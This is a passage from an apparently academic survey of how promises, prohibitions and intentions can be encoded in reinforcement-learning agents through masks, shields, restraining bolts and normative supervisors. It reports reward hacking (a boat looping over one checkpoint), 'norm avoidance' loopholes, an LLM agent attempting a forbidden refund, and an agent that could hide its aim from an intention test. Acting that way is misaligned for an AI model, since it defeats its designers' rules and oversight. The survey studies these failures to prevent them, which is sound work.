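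This separation lets the same bolt work on different agents. In the video game Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. De Giacomo and colleagues attached a bolt that rewarded agents for removing the columns of bricks from left to right. One agent could only move the paddle, while another could also shoot at the bricks. Both learned to clear the columns in order, with different policies. Unlike a mask, a bolt can also push an agent to achieve something, by rewarding it for doing so.

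But "optimal" here means optimal for the sum of the ordinary rewards and the bolt's rewards. Suppose a bolt gives the agent a reward of r at every step at which it has broken no promise. Breaking one loses the agent all later bolt rewards, worth r/(1 − γ) at the moment of choice, so an optimal agent discloses the secret whenever it gains more than that. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, a gain above 10 is enough. De Giacomo and colleagues state that they do not guarantee compliance during or after training, since a designer may ask for things the agent cannot do.

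Even a large enough reward may fail in practice. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, trained an agent to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region while avoiding a blue one. Small purple regions paid an ordinary reward. The agent received nothing for the formula until it had completed a full round, and it learned to collect the purple rewards and ignore the formula. Shah and colleagues had proved that the formula takes priority for an optimal agent if its weight exceeds

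(R_max − R_min)/(ε(1 − γ))

where ε is a lower bound on how much better the best policies satisfy the formula than any others do. This resembles the earlier threshold for penalties. As ε is often unknown, they treat the weight as a setting to adjust by experiment. Their own remedy is to reward partial progress towards satisfying the formula, which makes learning easier but still relies on reward.

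### Pure-past action masking

For the promised secret, a pure-past mask attaches ¬(¬release S promise) to "disclose" and an always-true formula to "withhold" and "stop". At each step, the program updates the truth value of every subformula and removes the actions whose formulas are false.

Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is permitted after any history. The rule against revealing the secret meets this condition because the agent may always withhold it. The six conflicting promises can leave the agent with no permitted action, and these logics are poor at representing what it should do then.

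Under that assumption, their Theorem 1 reduces learning under the mask to ordinary learning on augmented states, each of which pairs a world state with the truth values of all the parts of the formulas. As with an automaton's memory states, an optimal policy on these augmented states does at least as well as any policy that obeys the mask and uses the whole history.

The number of augmented states grows at most exponentially with the size of the formulas, while the number of features that describe a state grows only linearly. The number of states may be much smaller than this limit. For example, the formula for the secret has five parts, counting the whole formula, which would allow 32 combinations of truth values, but the program only has to store b.

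Their Theorem 2 shows that masks can express what shields can. For every shield, there is a pure-past mask with which the agent learns a policy that satisfies the same safety property, provided the mask has access to the agent's actions, the shield's observations and the current state of the shield's abstraction. The theorem does not guarantee that this mask is small, because the proof builds each action's formula from the states of the shield's automaton, and there may be doubly exponentially many states.

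A mask also takes less computation because the designer does the planning. In the mask version of the water tank, the formula for opening the valve requires the level to be at most 93 litres, and the formula for closing it requires at least 4. The shield's program computed these two numbers, but the designer of a mask has to know them. If the designer wrote 96 instead of 93, the tank could overflow even though the agent followed the mask perfectly. This hardly matters for a ban on disclosing a secret, because the forbidden act is itself one of the actions and avoiding it requires no planning. It matters more for promises to deliver something by a certain day, where the agent may fail because of what it did a week earlier.

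### Two experiments with masks

Varricchione and colleagues compared a mask with a restraining bolt in the robot-at-a-party example, set on a 5 × 5 grid. The robot earned a reward for each delivery. The mask prevented it from serving any guest a second snack or a second drink, and from serving alcohol to minors.

Over 10 runs of 4,000 iterations each, the robot with the mask earned a higher median reward than the robot with the bolt and took less time to learn to complete all four serving tasks. The robot with the bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times per run, or about once every 24 iterations, while the masked robot could not break them.

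The violations were counted during training, when both robots chose actions at random about a fifth of the time (an exploration rate of 0.2), so the count is weak evidence of how a trained robot would behave under a bolt. The violations still matter if the robot trains among real guests, because they would affect those guests. The masked robot's faster learning is useful evidence that a prohibition need not slow an agent down. Varricchione and colleagues attribute it to the smaller number of actions that robot had to try.

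In the boat race, a boat should sail clockwise round a track with a checkpoint on each side. It loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 whenever it enters a checkpoint from the correct direction. The boat can therefore earn 3 − 2 = 1 point for every two steps by going back and forth over a single checkpoint. The mask permits it to move west only if

¬(north ∨ west) S (south ∨ east)

is true, which means that the last checkpoint it passed was the southern or the eastern one. The formulas for the other directions are similar. Performance is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise moves. After 200,000 training steps, the masked boat had a median performance of 100, the maximum, and the unmasked boat had a median of 0 because it had learned to go back and forth.

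A mask based only on position could not have achieved this in the same way, because whether a move is permitted depends on where the boat has been. However, the designers knew about the loophole and wrote formulas to close it, so the experiment doesn't show that a mask protects against loopholes nobody has noticed. A modeller using such formulas could also easily violate the assumption that some action is always permitted. None of the four formulas is true before the boat has visited a checkpoint, so a boat that started between two checkpoints could not move unless the modeller added an exception.

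### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods still rely on training to produce compliance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, convert each violation of a formula into a penalty and adjust the penalties' weight during training. The method consistently reduced violations in tests that included a driving simulator, but did not rule them out.

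Automaton-constrained Q-learning, the method of Manganaris and colleagues, directly uses the distinction between safety and liveness. It searches the automaton for transitions into states from which the task can no longer succeed, and turns them into conditions that the agent must avoid. It uses the remaining transitions as goals to reach. The agent then picks the most rewarding action among those it predicts to be safe. The method needs no abstraction, but the agent has to learn to predict safety from experience. Manganaris and colleagues prove only that, with finitely many states and actions, the predictions converge to the correct ones as training continues indefinitely.

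One of their five test tasks has the same form as a promise with a release. The robot must stay out of a region until it reaches a first goal, after which the restriction lapses and it must reach a second goal. Success rates were 97.5% for a simulated quadcopter, 87.5% for a four-legged robot and 60% for a simple moving point, while two older methods achieved between 0% and 2.5%. The 60% is an average over five training runs, and the reported spread is so large that three runs must have always succeeded and two always failed. A failure could also mean the robot missed a goal, so these figures don't give the rate of violations.

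Manganaris and colleagues also tested an agent that predicted a discounted sum of violations instead of whether it would ever commit one. Success on the tasks with prohibitions fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, so the yes-or-no prediction seems easier to learn.

Other researchers have applied hard checks to language models that act by calling software tools, such as those for looking up an order or issuing a refund. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present one such system, Agent-C, in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. A designer writes rules about the order in which things must happen. For example, the agent may look up an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. Before each call, a program checks whether adding the call to the list of past calls would break a rule. If it would, the model has to try again until it produces a permitted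 call or runs out of attempts.

Unlike the formulas above, these rules can refer to any order number. Formulas built from fixed true-or-false statements would need a separate bit for each order. Agent-C instead keeps the whole list of calls.

On simulated customer-service tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed in compliance with the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% and from 66.1% to 70.6%, respectively. Compliance was measured against the rules as the designer wrote them. Telling a model about a rule doesn't ensure that the model follows it. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to the wrong account even though its instructions forbade this.

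When there are several agents, the safety of one agent's act may depend on what the others do. Suppose the agent and the colleague each know half of the secret, and the secret gets out only if both speak. If each one's mask must prevent the leak whatever the other does, neither may ever speak. In *Pure Past Action Masking for Safe Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Luchi (2025) splits a single mask over the joint actions of all the agents into individual masks. The agents can then act without communicating, and Luchi proves that the individual masks keep the joint mask's safety guarantee.

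In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) address the actions that such splitting can lose. They give each agent its own temporal formula as an obligation, and call the set of obligations a contract. If the colleague's obligation is always to keep quiet, the agent may speak. Agents may rely on one another's obligations circularly, which is sound because a program checks the whole contract at once. During training, the system chooses among the approved contracts by the whole team's reward.

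The team's reward would then determine whether the agent or the colleague has to keep quiet. That may be acceptable for warehouse robots, but it's an odd way to decide who must keep a friend's secret. The difficulty arises because the agents share one rule that is agent-neutral in Hammerton's sense, that the secret must not get out. If each agent must instead keep its own promises, and can always do so by withholding, each formula refers only to that agent's promises, releases and disclosures. Separate masks then enforce all the rules without removing any permitted combination of actions, and the agents need no contract.

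## Exceptions, conflicts and duties after a violation

A formula that forbids disclosure between a promise and a release sorts histories into those that keep the rule and those that break it. Most people's understanding of a promise is more detailed. Suppose that four further rules apply to the secret:

- The agent may disclose it if somebody's life is in danger. This is an exception.
- The agent may tell the friend's sister, because the friend said so. Logicians call this a strong permission, whereas an act has only weak permission if no rule happens to forbid it.
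- The agent must testify about the secret if a court orders it to. This conflicts with the promise.
- If the agent breaks its promise, it must warn the friend so that he can prepare. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises only when someone violates another duty.

A modeller can write the first three rules into the conditions of the formula, for instance by forbidding disclosure only when a promise is in force and nobody is in danger. The modeller can add more exceptions, but must rewrite the formula each time. The duty to warn is harder to encode, because it applies to histories that the formula has already classed as failures.

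### After the agent breaks its promise

If an automaton moves to a memory state called "broken" when the agent discloses the secret it promised to keep, and then stays there, every continuation counts as a violation. The formula therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer one continuation to another. If warning the friend reduces the agent's reward at all, the agent will keep quiet.

The repair replaces "broken" with a state in which the agent owes a warning. It also adds an action, "warn", that is available in "public", carries the label {warning} and leaves the world as it is.

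| Memory state | Event | Next memory state | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | promise | bound | 0 |
| bound | release | free | 0 |
| bound | disclosure | owes a warning | c₁ |
| owes a warning | warning | free | 0 |
| owes a warning | anything else | owes a warning | c₂ |

In all other cases, the memory state stays the same and the agent receives no penalty. If the colleague leaks the secret, the agent remains "bound" and has no duty to warn.

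The last two rows would never apply if a mask always removed "disclose". They matter if the agent can disclose the secret by mistake, if its promises conflict, or if the modeller penalises disclosure instead of removing it. After disclosure, warning the friend at once reduces the agent's discounted return by an amount w, while staying silent for ever reduces it by c₂/(1 − γ). The agent therefore gives the warning if c₂ > (1 − γ)w. With γ = 0.9 and w = 10, any c₂ above 1 is enough.

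The two penalties rank three outcomes: keeping the promise, breaking it with a warning, and breaking it without one. A single temporal formula can rank only two.

### The dispute over temporal logic

Guido Governatori, who works on computer models of legal reasoning, has long argued that temporal logic is the wrong tool for norms. In *No Time for Compliance*, Governatori and Hashmi (2015) examined methods that use it to check whether a company's procedures comply with regulations, and gave an example, modelled on real norms, in which linear temporal logic produces a result that conflicts with the legal one. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori grants that temporal logic has worked well for verifying software and hardware, but holds that with real norms it either misses parts of normative reasoning or leads to conclusions that conflict with the expected legal outcome. One difference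 is that legal norms have to cover what happens when people break them, whereas engineers want a safety requirement never to fail.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) accept part of this objection. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they prove that no temporal formula can directly represent "p is obligatory when q". Suppose a history satisfied some formula O exactly when it complied with this obligation. The negation of O would then represent "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every history would satisfy the negation of O. A history that complied with the obligation would therefore satisfy both O and its negation, which is impossible.

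However, a modeller who just wants the agent to comply needs only a formula that is true of exactly those histories that contain no violation, such as G(q → p) for the obligation above. Neufeld and colleagues give an algorithm that builds such formulas from a set of rules. It goes through every combination of true-or-false state labels and uses a theorem prover to work out what is obligatory in each. If a combination leaves an obligation unmet, the formula rules it out. With n labels there are 2ⁿ combinations, but the algorithm runs only once, before training. It can handle exceptions, conflicts between ranked rules, and constitutive norms, which define one thing as counting as another ("emailing the secret counts as disclosing it"). Because it checks one state at a time, the labels for the secret example would have to include "a promise is in force", so the modeller still needs the memory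 state.

The algorithm can prohibit more than intended because it describes an act by the labels before and after it. In the test game, a merchant crosses a forest to a market, collecting wood and ore on the way. A rule against felling a tree while already carrying wood became a ban on going from a square with a tree to a square with wood. This would also stop the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring square where wood was already lying. A ban on going from "talk" to "public" has the same problem. Labelling the agent's own acts fixes both.

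Contrary-to-duty obligations are a more basic obstacle. Neufeld and colleagues consider two standards of compliance. Under full compliance, the agent violates no duty, so it never breaks a promise and never owes a warning. Adding the duty to warn therefore leaves the formula's meaning unchanged. Under weak compliance, whenever the agent violates a duty, it fulfils the duty that this violation triggers. The formula then permits the agent to keep breaking promises to its friend as long as it warns him each time. The same problem arises in a well-known example from the philosophical literature, where the duty "if you kill, you ought to kill gently" should not make gentle murder permissible.

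Both faults appeared in the merchant test. The merchant had to stay out of areas with bandits and, if attacked, hand over its goods, but every route passed through at least one such area. Under full compliance it could not leave home, and under weak compliance its best route went through two dangerous areas even though it could have avoided the second. Neufeld and colleagues picked these routes by hand because the shielding software was still under development, but their proofs do not depend on the test.

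Governatori's objection therefore holds against encoding a whole set of norms in a single formula. The problem arises because such a formula can only be satisfied or violated, not because of its temporal operators. A modeller can instead give each duty its own formula and penalty, as in the table above.

### Defeasible rules and the normative supervisor

Another response is to reason in a logic designed for norms. In defeasible deontic logic, a rule normally yields its conclusion but gives way to stronger rules against it. The rules for the secret could be:

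- r₁: promised ⇒ the agent ought not to disclose
- r₂: danger ⇝ disclosing
- r₃: court order ⇒ the agent ought to disclose
- r₄: promised and disclosed ⇒ the agent ought to warn the friend

The arrow ⇒ marks a defeasible rule, and ⇝ marks a defeater, which can block a contrary conclusion but establishes no duty. The modeller declares that r₃ is stronger than r₁. The theorem prover derives a duty only if an applicable rule supports it and a stronger rule overrides each applicable rule against it. If the agent has promised and nothing else has happened, r₁ forbids disclosure. If there is also danger, r₂ blocks r₁ and the agent may disclose. If there is a court order instead, r₃ overrides r₁ and the agent must disclose.

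The logic separates what ought to happen from what does happen. After a betrayal, the prover can derive that the agent ought not to disclose, even though it has disclosed, and r₄ adds the duty to warn. As written, r₄ also requires a warning after testimony in court, which seems right.

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues put such a prover between an agent and its environment. At every step, the supervisor translates the situation into facts, derives the duties that apply, and blocks actions that would violate them. If no action complies, it selects a "lesser evil", so it can still advise an agent that has made six conflicting promises. It also logs violations. The designer can change the norms without retraining the agent.

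*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) tested the supervisor in the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player can sometimes eat the ghosts that chase it. A "vegan" set of norms forbade eating any ghost, and a "vegetarian" set allowed the player to eat only one of them. Other sets made it harder to win, added permissions, or included a duty that applied after a violation. The tests were largely successful, but some violations still occurred under the vegan and vegetarian norms. The team used the log to find out how each violation had happened and to write further norms against it.

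The supervisor checks only the next action, so it doesn't steer the agent away from situations in which every action is a violation. Neufeld's (2023) thesis, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes a second method in which the prover punishes violations during training, so the agent can learn to plan ahead. Neufeld judges both methods "effective, albeit flawed" and recommends using them together. Neufeld (2024) refined these techniques in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*. They still take a lot of computation, because the prover has to run every time the agent enters a new state in training.

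*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) points to another difficulty with punishing violations. If the agent's own conduct has made it impossible to obey every norm, the designer may want to punish whatever it does next, though not always equally. Suppose the agent promised one friend to keep the secret and another to reveal it. If the modeller ranks the second promise higher, it overrides the first and the prover reports no violation, even though the agent caused the conflict. The paper suggests penalties that depend on how much of the set of norms the agent violates.

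### Penalising each violation separately

Restraining bolts attach rewards to temporal formulas without a prover. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) adapted them to norms by penalising violations instead of rewarding compliance. An agent complies with "if attacked, hand over your goods" whenever nobody is attacking it, so a reward for compliance would accrue at each of those steps and give the agent a reason to delay.

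Their example is a small map on which the merchant earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells, but may not take wood from trees. Let r be the reward for each compliant step, and let γ = 0.9. The merchant leaves the tree alone only if r is above 103.1, but if r is above 60.0, it prefers to linger among the bandits and collect the reward, so no value of r works. This result assumes that the merchant loses only one step's reward when it takes wood. If it lost all later rewards too, as it would under a formula that stayed false, any r between about 22 and 60 would make it choose the compliant route over both taking wood and lingering, though the designer would still have to find that range.

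Once a formula describing a violation becomes true, it stays true, so its automaton also ends in a dead state. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. They tested the method on the merchant with a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods when attacked. After 5,000 rounds of training, the merchant went through the unavoidable first area, gave up its goods there, and took a safe route around the second. Without the reset, it would have entered the second area too, because it would have received the penalty either way.

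The penalty for breaking the main duty can be so much smaller because having to hand over the goods already discourages the merchant from meeting bandits. The same applies to the secret. If disclosing it brings a gain of g and the agent would then warn the friend, the agent keeps its promise whenever c₁ + γw > g. The more reward the agent loses by carrying out the duty of repair, the smaller the penalty for the betrayal can be.

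In two further tests, the merchant felled only one tree when the rules allowed only one, and took a shorter, less profitable route to reach the market by sunset. These tests show that the method can produce the intended behaviour in a small game, but not how often an agent would break the rules elsewhere. The designers had to find the penalties by trial and error, but running the method takes little computation because a program can look up each automaton's next state in a table.

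An agent can also abuse an exception. If it may disclose the secret when someone is in danger, it has a reason to put someone in danger. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designer didn't intend. A modeller could add a memory state that records whether the agent caused the danger, and withhold the exception if it did. But sometimes the agent has an independent reason to trigger the exception, as in Alcaraz's cases where it can reach a second goal only by passing through a state that lifts the norm protecting the first. The memory state would not distinguish such an agent from one looking for a loophole.

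### Weighing conflicting norms

When an agent can't obey all its norms, it needs some way to choose between them. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give each norm a temporal formula and a positive weight. At every step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. Suspending a norm leaves its automaton in its current state for that step, so one breach doesn't doom the rest of the history, but the agent incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. It then looks for the policy with the lowest expected value of

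W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + …

where Wₜ is the total weight of the norms it suspends at step t.

This approach was tested on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms: keeping the rooms clean (weight 1), not interrupting people who were talking (weight 5), avoiding damage to itself (weight 200), and not injuring people or allowing them to be injured (weight 40,000). The discount rate γ was 0.99.

| Situation | Cost of each option | Robot's choice |
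|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but is drying up | wait: 2.97; vacuum: 200 | wait |
| Broken glass could injure a person, whom the robot can't warn | ignore for one step: at least 5,001; vacuum: 200 | vacuum |
| Broken glass again, but the robot can interrupt the person's phone call to warn them | warn and leave the glass: 103.96; vacuum: 200 | warn |

The last choice depends on the discount factor. Leaving the glass on the floor forever contributes 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 of the 103.96. At γ = 0.995 it would contribute 200, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself rather than interrupt the call. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting the wrongness of later violations is debatable.

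Weights also let many small breaches outweigh a serious one. Suppose the promise to the friend has weight 5 and each delivery from the workshop has weight 1. At γ = 0.99, the agent keeps the secret if doing so means missing five deliveries on days 3 to 7, since their discounted total is 4.76. If it would also miss a delivery on day 8, the total rises to 5.68 and the agent betrays its friend. A deontologist who thinks that no number of missed deliveries justifies a betrayal will reject any finite weight.

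The computation grows quickly with the number of norms, too. There are 2ⁿ ways to keep or suspend n norms at each step, which is 16 for the robot's four norms and more than a million for 20. The method also assumes the agent knows all the transition probabilities.

Ranking the norms strictly would prevent such trade-offs but, like any lexical order, becomes very demanding when outcomes are uncertain. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) therefore lets a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a small loss on a higher-ranked one. Its version of normative restraining bolts uses neural networks instead of tables of states to handle larger environments, and searches for suitable penalties by sampling.

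### Duties derived from value

All these methods need someone to write the duties down. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) instead derive them from a value function, using expected act utilitarian deontic logic. This is a "stit" logic, short for "sees to it that". An agent sees to it that A if A holds in every history that remains possible after its action. An action is optimal if no other has a higher expected value, assuming the best choices afterwards. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. They also define a version for whole policies, in which the agent ought to bring about whatever every optimal policy guarantees. A can be a statement about probabilities, such as "the chance of never entering the playground is at least 0.75".

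To test for such a duty, their program computes an optimal policy, deletes all other actions, and checks whether A holds in what remains. In a model with 50,000 states and 15 actions in each, the reported checks took 21 to 25 seconds. If several policies are optimal, the program picks one, which can lead to a wrong result because in this logic two incompatible acts can both be optional only if they tie for the highest value. If disclosing and withholding tied for an agent that had made no promise, the program might pick withholding and wrongly report a duty to withhold.

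They also give a method for changing a policy that fails to meet a given obligation, by adjusting the probability of each action in each state. In their example, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in high wind, and should avoid a playground with probability at least 0.75. While the chance of avoiding the playground is below 0.75, the method makes the changes that raise this chance fastest. Otherwise, it makes the changes that raise expected reward fastest. The reward fell from its maximum of 142 to almost 120, compared with less than 110 when the method averaged the two directions of change.

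Another rule allowed the drone to fly over the playground if it also visited a checkpoint for inspection. The policy that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40, so avoiding the playground seemed much better. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain in a footnote that this happened because the Markov property prevented the drone from changing its route after the inspection. They write that visiting the checkpoint would have been the better policy if the drone could have changed its route. Adding one memory state to record the inspection would allow it to do so.

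Their treatment of contrary-to-duty obligations has a similar gap. If the drone ought to reach the checkpoint but slips north, it acquires a duty to try to return to the start. The program confirms this by moving the drone north and computing what is optimal from there. But the result would be the same if the drone had flown north on purpose, because the state doesn't record how it got there. A duty to warn a friend exists only because of the earlier betrayal, so encoding it would again require memory, as well as a reward that penalises silence.

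Makarova and Abbas look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a deontic constraint. Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint and goes through the states one by one. For each action available in a state, it computes the probability of satisfying the formula if the agent takes that action and then follows the current policy. It discards actions whose probability is below the required threshold, and switches to the most rewarding remaining action if this improves the policy. It stops when a full pass through the states changes nothing.

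There is a gap in the proof that the result satisfies the constraint and that no permitted change in a single state would improve it. The algorithm checks the threshold in the state where it makes the change, but the constraint applies to the starting state. Suppose the agent must reach a target with probability at least 0.4, and the start leads to state s half the time and to a dead end otherwise. If the current action in s always reaches the target, the overall probability is 0.5. An action that reaches the target half the time passes the check in s, but reduces the overall probability to 0.25. Recomputing the probability from the start before accepting each change would fix this.

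A policy that no single change can improve may still be far from the best. In an example with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best policy that satisfied the constraint had a value of 78.71. Adding random changes helped the algorithm escape such policies, but with a more complex constraint it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

Whether a duty derived from value is deontological depends partly on what the value function rewards. If it rewards only the agent's gain from disclosing, the logic implies that the agent *ought* to disclose, whatever it promised. If it only penalises disclosing at (talk, 1), an agent that promised ought not to disclose, and an agent that made no promise has no duty either way. The second value function gives the deontologist's verdicts, but the modeller had to know them to choose the reward. As with consequentialising,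 a deontologist can accept the verdicts and still deny that maximising value explains them.

Makarova and Abbas notice a related circularity. They give the agent an explicit reward for its mission and an implicit one from which its duties follow, but they never construct the implicit reward. If no reward on individual states can express a duty, someone has to specify which whole histories are best, and this calls for a logical formula. That formula then determines the value function that was supposed to explain the duty. They acknowledge that this seems to make a separate value function for duties unnecessary.

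The algorithm takes a formula from the designer and rules out policies that violate it, however much reward they offer. This is close to a side constraint, except that the formula only has to hold with a required probability. The drone could have avoided the playground with a probability of up to 0.998, but its final policy stayed near the required 0.75 because taking more risk earned more reward. This tolerance makes sense for gusts of wind, but if the rule were to keep a promise with probability at least 0.75, an agent with enough to gain would break its promise one time in four.

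## Prohibitions that depend on intention

Some deontologists forbid acting for certain reasons, and adding memory to the state does not encode this kind of prohibition. Suppose the friend's secret is that his workshop uses a toxic solvent. A worker there has fallen ill, and a doctor can treat her only if the agent names the solvent. The agent and the doctor have to talk in a crowded waiting room, so telling the doctor also makes the secret public. The rule forbids the agent from disclosing the secret in order to make it public.

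Two agents have different reasons to disclose the secret. The helper wants the doctor to be able to treat the worker, and the exposer wants the secret to become public. Let x be 1 if the worker gets treatment and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if the secret becomes public and 0 if not. The helper's utility is x and the exposer's is y. We leave out the colleague for now, so disclosing makes both x and y 1, and withholding makes both 0. Both agents therefore disclose.

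The helper's and the exposer's histories match step for step, including the act labels. An automaton that reads these histories ends in the same memory state for both, so a mask has to permit both disclosures or neither. Comparing whole policies doesn't distinguish the agents either, since both follow the same one. They differ only in what they would do in other circumstances. If the doctor already knew about the solvent, the exposer would still have a reason to speak, but the helper would not.

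### When an agent intends an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds a definition of intention on this difference in three steps. The first compares the agent's action with an alternative. The agent intended an outcome that its action caused if it would find the alternative just as good once the alternative was certain to produce that outcome.

| What happens | Helper's utility | Exposer's utility |
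|---|---|---|
| The agent discloses | 1 | 1 |
| It withholds | 0 | 0 |
| It withholds, but the worker gets treatment anyway | 1 | 0 |
| It withholds, but the secret becomes public anyway | 0 | 1 |

If the worker were sure to get treatment, the helper would be indifferent to withholding, so it intended the treatment. It would make the same choice if publicity were guaranteed, so publicity was a side effect. By the same test, the exposer intended the publicity, and the treatment was a side effect.

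The second step deals with agents that have several reasons for acting. An agent with utility x + y gets 2 by disclosing. Guaranteeing only the treatment, or only the publicity, makes withholding worth 1, so the first version implies that the agent intended neither. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a minimal set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative just as good. Here that set contains both outcomes, so the agent intended both. Requiring the set to be minimal excludes side effects. Guaranteeing both treatment and publicity would also make withholding just as good for the helper, but guaranteeing treatment alone is enough, so publicity still doesn't count as intended.

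The third step deals with chance. A "setting" is one complete outcome of all the chance events. Suppose the example again includes the colleague, who leaks the secret with probability p if the agent withholds it. The exposer gets 1 by disclosing and p by withholding. If the secret were also guaranteed to become public in the settings where the colleague would have kept quiet, the value of withholding would rise to 1. Those settings form the smallest sufficient set, so the exposer intentionally makes the secret public only in them.

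This is awkward for a rule about motives. As with Franz and Hans, it seems irrelevant that somebody else would have done the same. The exposer spoke to publicise the secret and succeeded, whatever the colleague was about to do. A modeller could avoid the problem by forbidding disclosure if the agent would intentionally cause publicity in any setting it considers possible.

The full definition compares policies in a causal model, which has a function for how each variable depends on the others. An agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if, for some alternative policy π′,

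E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the chosen variables fixed as they would be under π]

where the modeller fixes the variables only in the chosen settings. The outcome and the actual setting must be among those chosen, and no smaller choice may satisfy the inequality. The model represents what the agent believes. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him, becomes agitated, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

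### Best outcomes, comparisons and incentives

Ward and colleagues started from a definition in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). That definition uses a similar test for whether an agent intends to affect a variable, and adds that the agent intends whichever value is best for it among those it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a recommender system that shows addictive videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the system. Under the older definition, the system intends only the viewing that happens while the user sleeps, which it cannot influence. The new definition instead counts the viewing that the system causes as intended and the viewing during sleep as unintended. Ward and colleagues also prove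 that an agent's decision is always an actual cause, in the agent's own model, of whatever the agent intentionally causes.

Both definitions let the modeller choose which alternatives to compare. Suppose the agent with utility x + y could also have told the doctor privately, for a utility of 1. It announced the secret for both treatment and publicity if the alternative is withholding it, but only for publicity if the alternative is telling the doctor privately. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who saves one person instead of two because saving the two would ruin his new shoes. Comparing his action only with doing nothing doesn't reveal his concern for the shoes, so they suggest including the morally best action among the alternatives.

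The new definition is also closely linked to what Tom Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has such an incentive over a variable if being able to control that variable separately from its other effects on the world would change the agent's utility. A causal graph permits this incentive only if a path runs from the decision through the variable to the agent's utility. Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same kind of path. The helper's graph has no arrow from publicity to utility, so the helper cannot intend publicity. The exposer's graph has that arrow, but the arrow alone shows only that an agent with that graph could intend publicity.

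The definition covers a single decision, which in an MDP can be the choice of a whole policy. It can therefore identify the intention with which an agent adopts the policy "promise, then disclose". But it doesn't assign a separate intention to each step, so it cannot represent an agent that promised sincerely and later changed its mind.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

An observer who doesn't know an agent's utilities can test for intention by fixing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their definition if the agent meets two conditions. It must choose an optimal policy under every such change to its environment, and it must prefer its original policy to an alternative only when the original earns strictly more. The observer also needs the same causal model as the agent. If the doctor has already begun treatment,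 the helper will fall silent and the exposer will keep talking. But an exposer that recognised the test might also fall silent, giving up some utility to hide its aim, which would violate the first condition.

Ward and colleagues applied the test to earlier results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did not head for the end when the coin was nearby, so it intended to get the coin.

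They also applied the test to the language model GPT-4. It told a user who feared a heart attack to call for help, and recommended aspirin only once the user added that an ambulance was coming. By the test, it had intended the user to get medical help. In a less convincing case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or give more weight to harmlessness. Adding a sentence to a prompt rarely changes only the outcome being tested, so such tests are weak evidence about a language model's reasons.

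Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure evidence of intention directly in an MDP. Let q(s) be the probability that the agent's policy reaches a given event from state s, and let q_max(s) and q_min(s) be the highest and lowest probabilities among a set of comparison policies. Their intention quotient is

ρ(s) = (q(s) − q_min(s))/(q_max(s) − q_min(s))

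The denominator is the agent's "scope of agency", or how much its choices matter. The value for a whole run is an average of the quotients that gives more weight to states with more agency.

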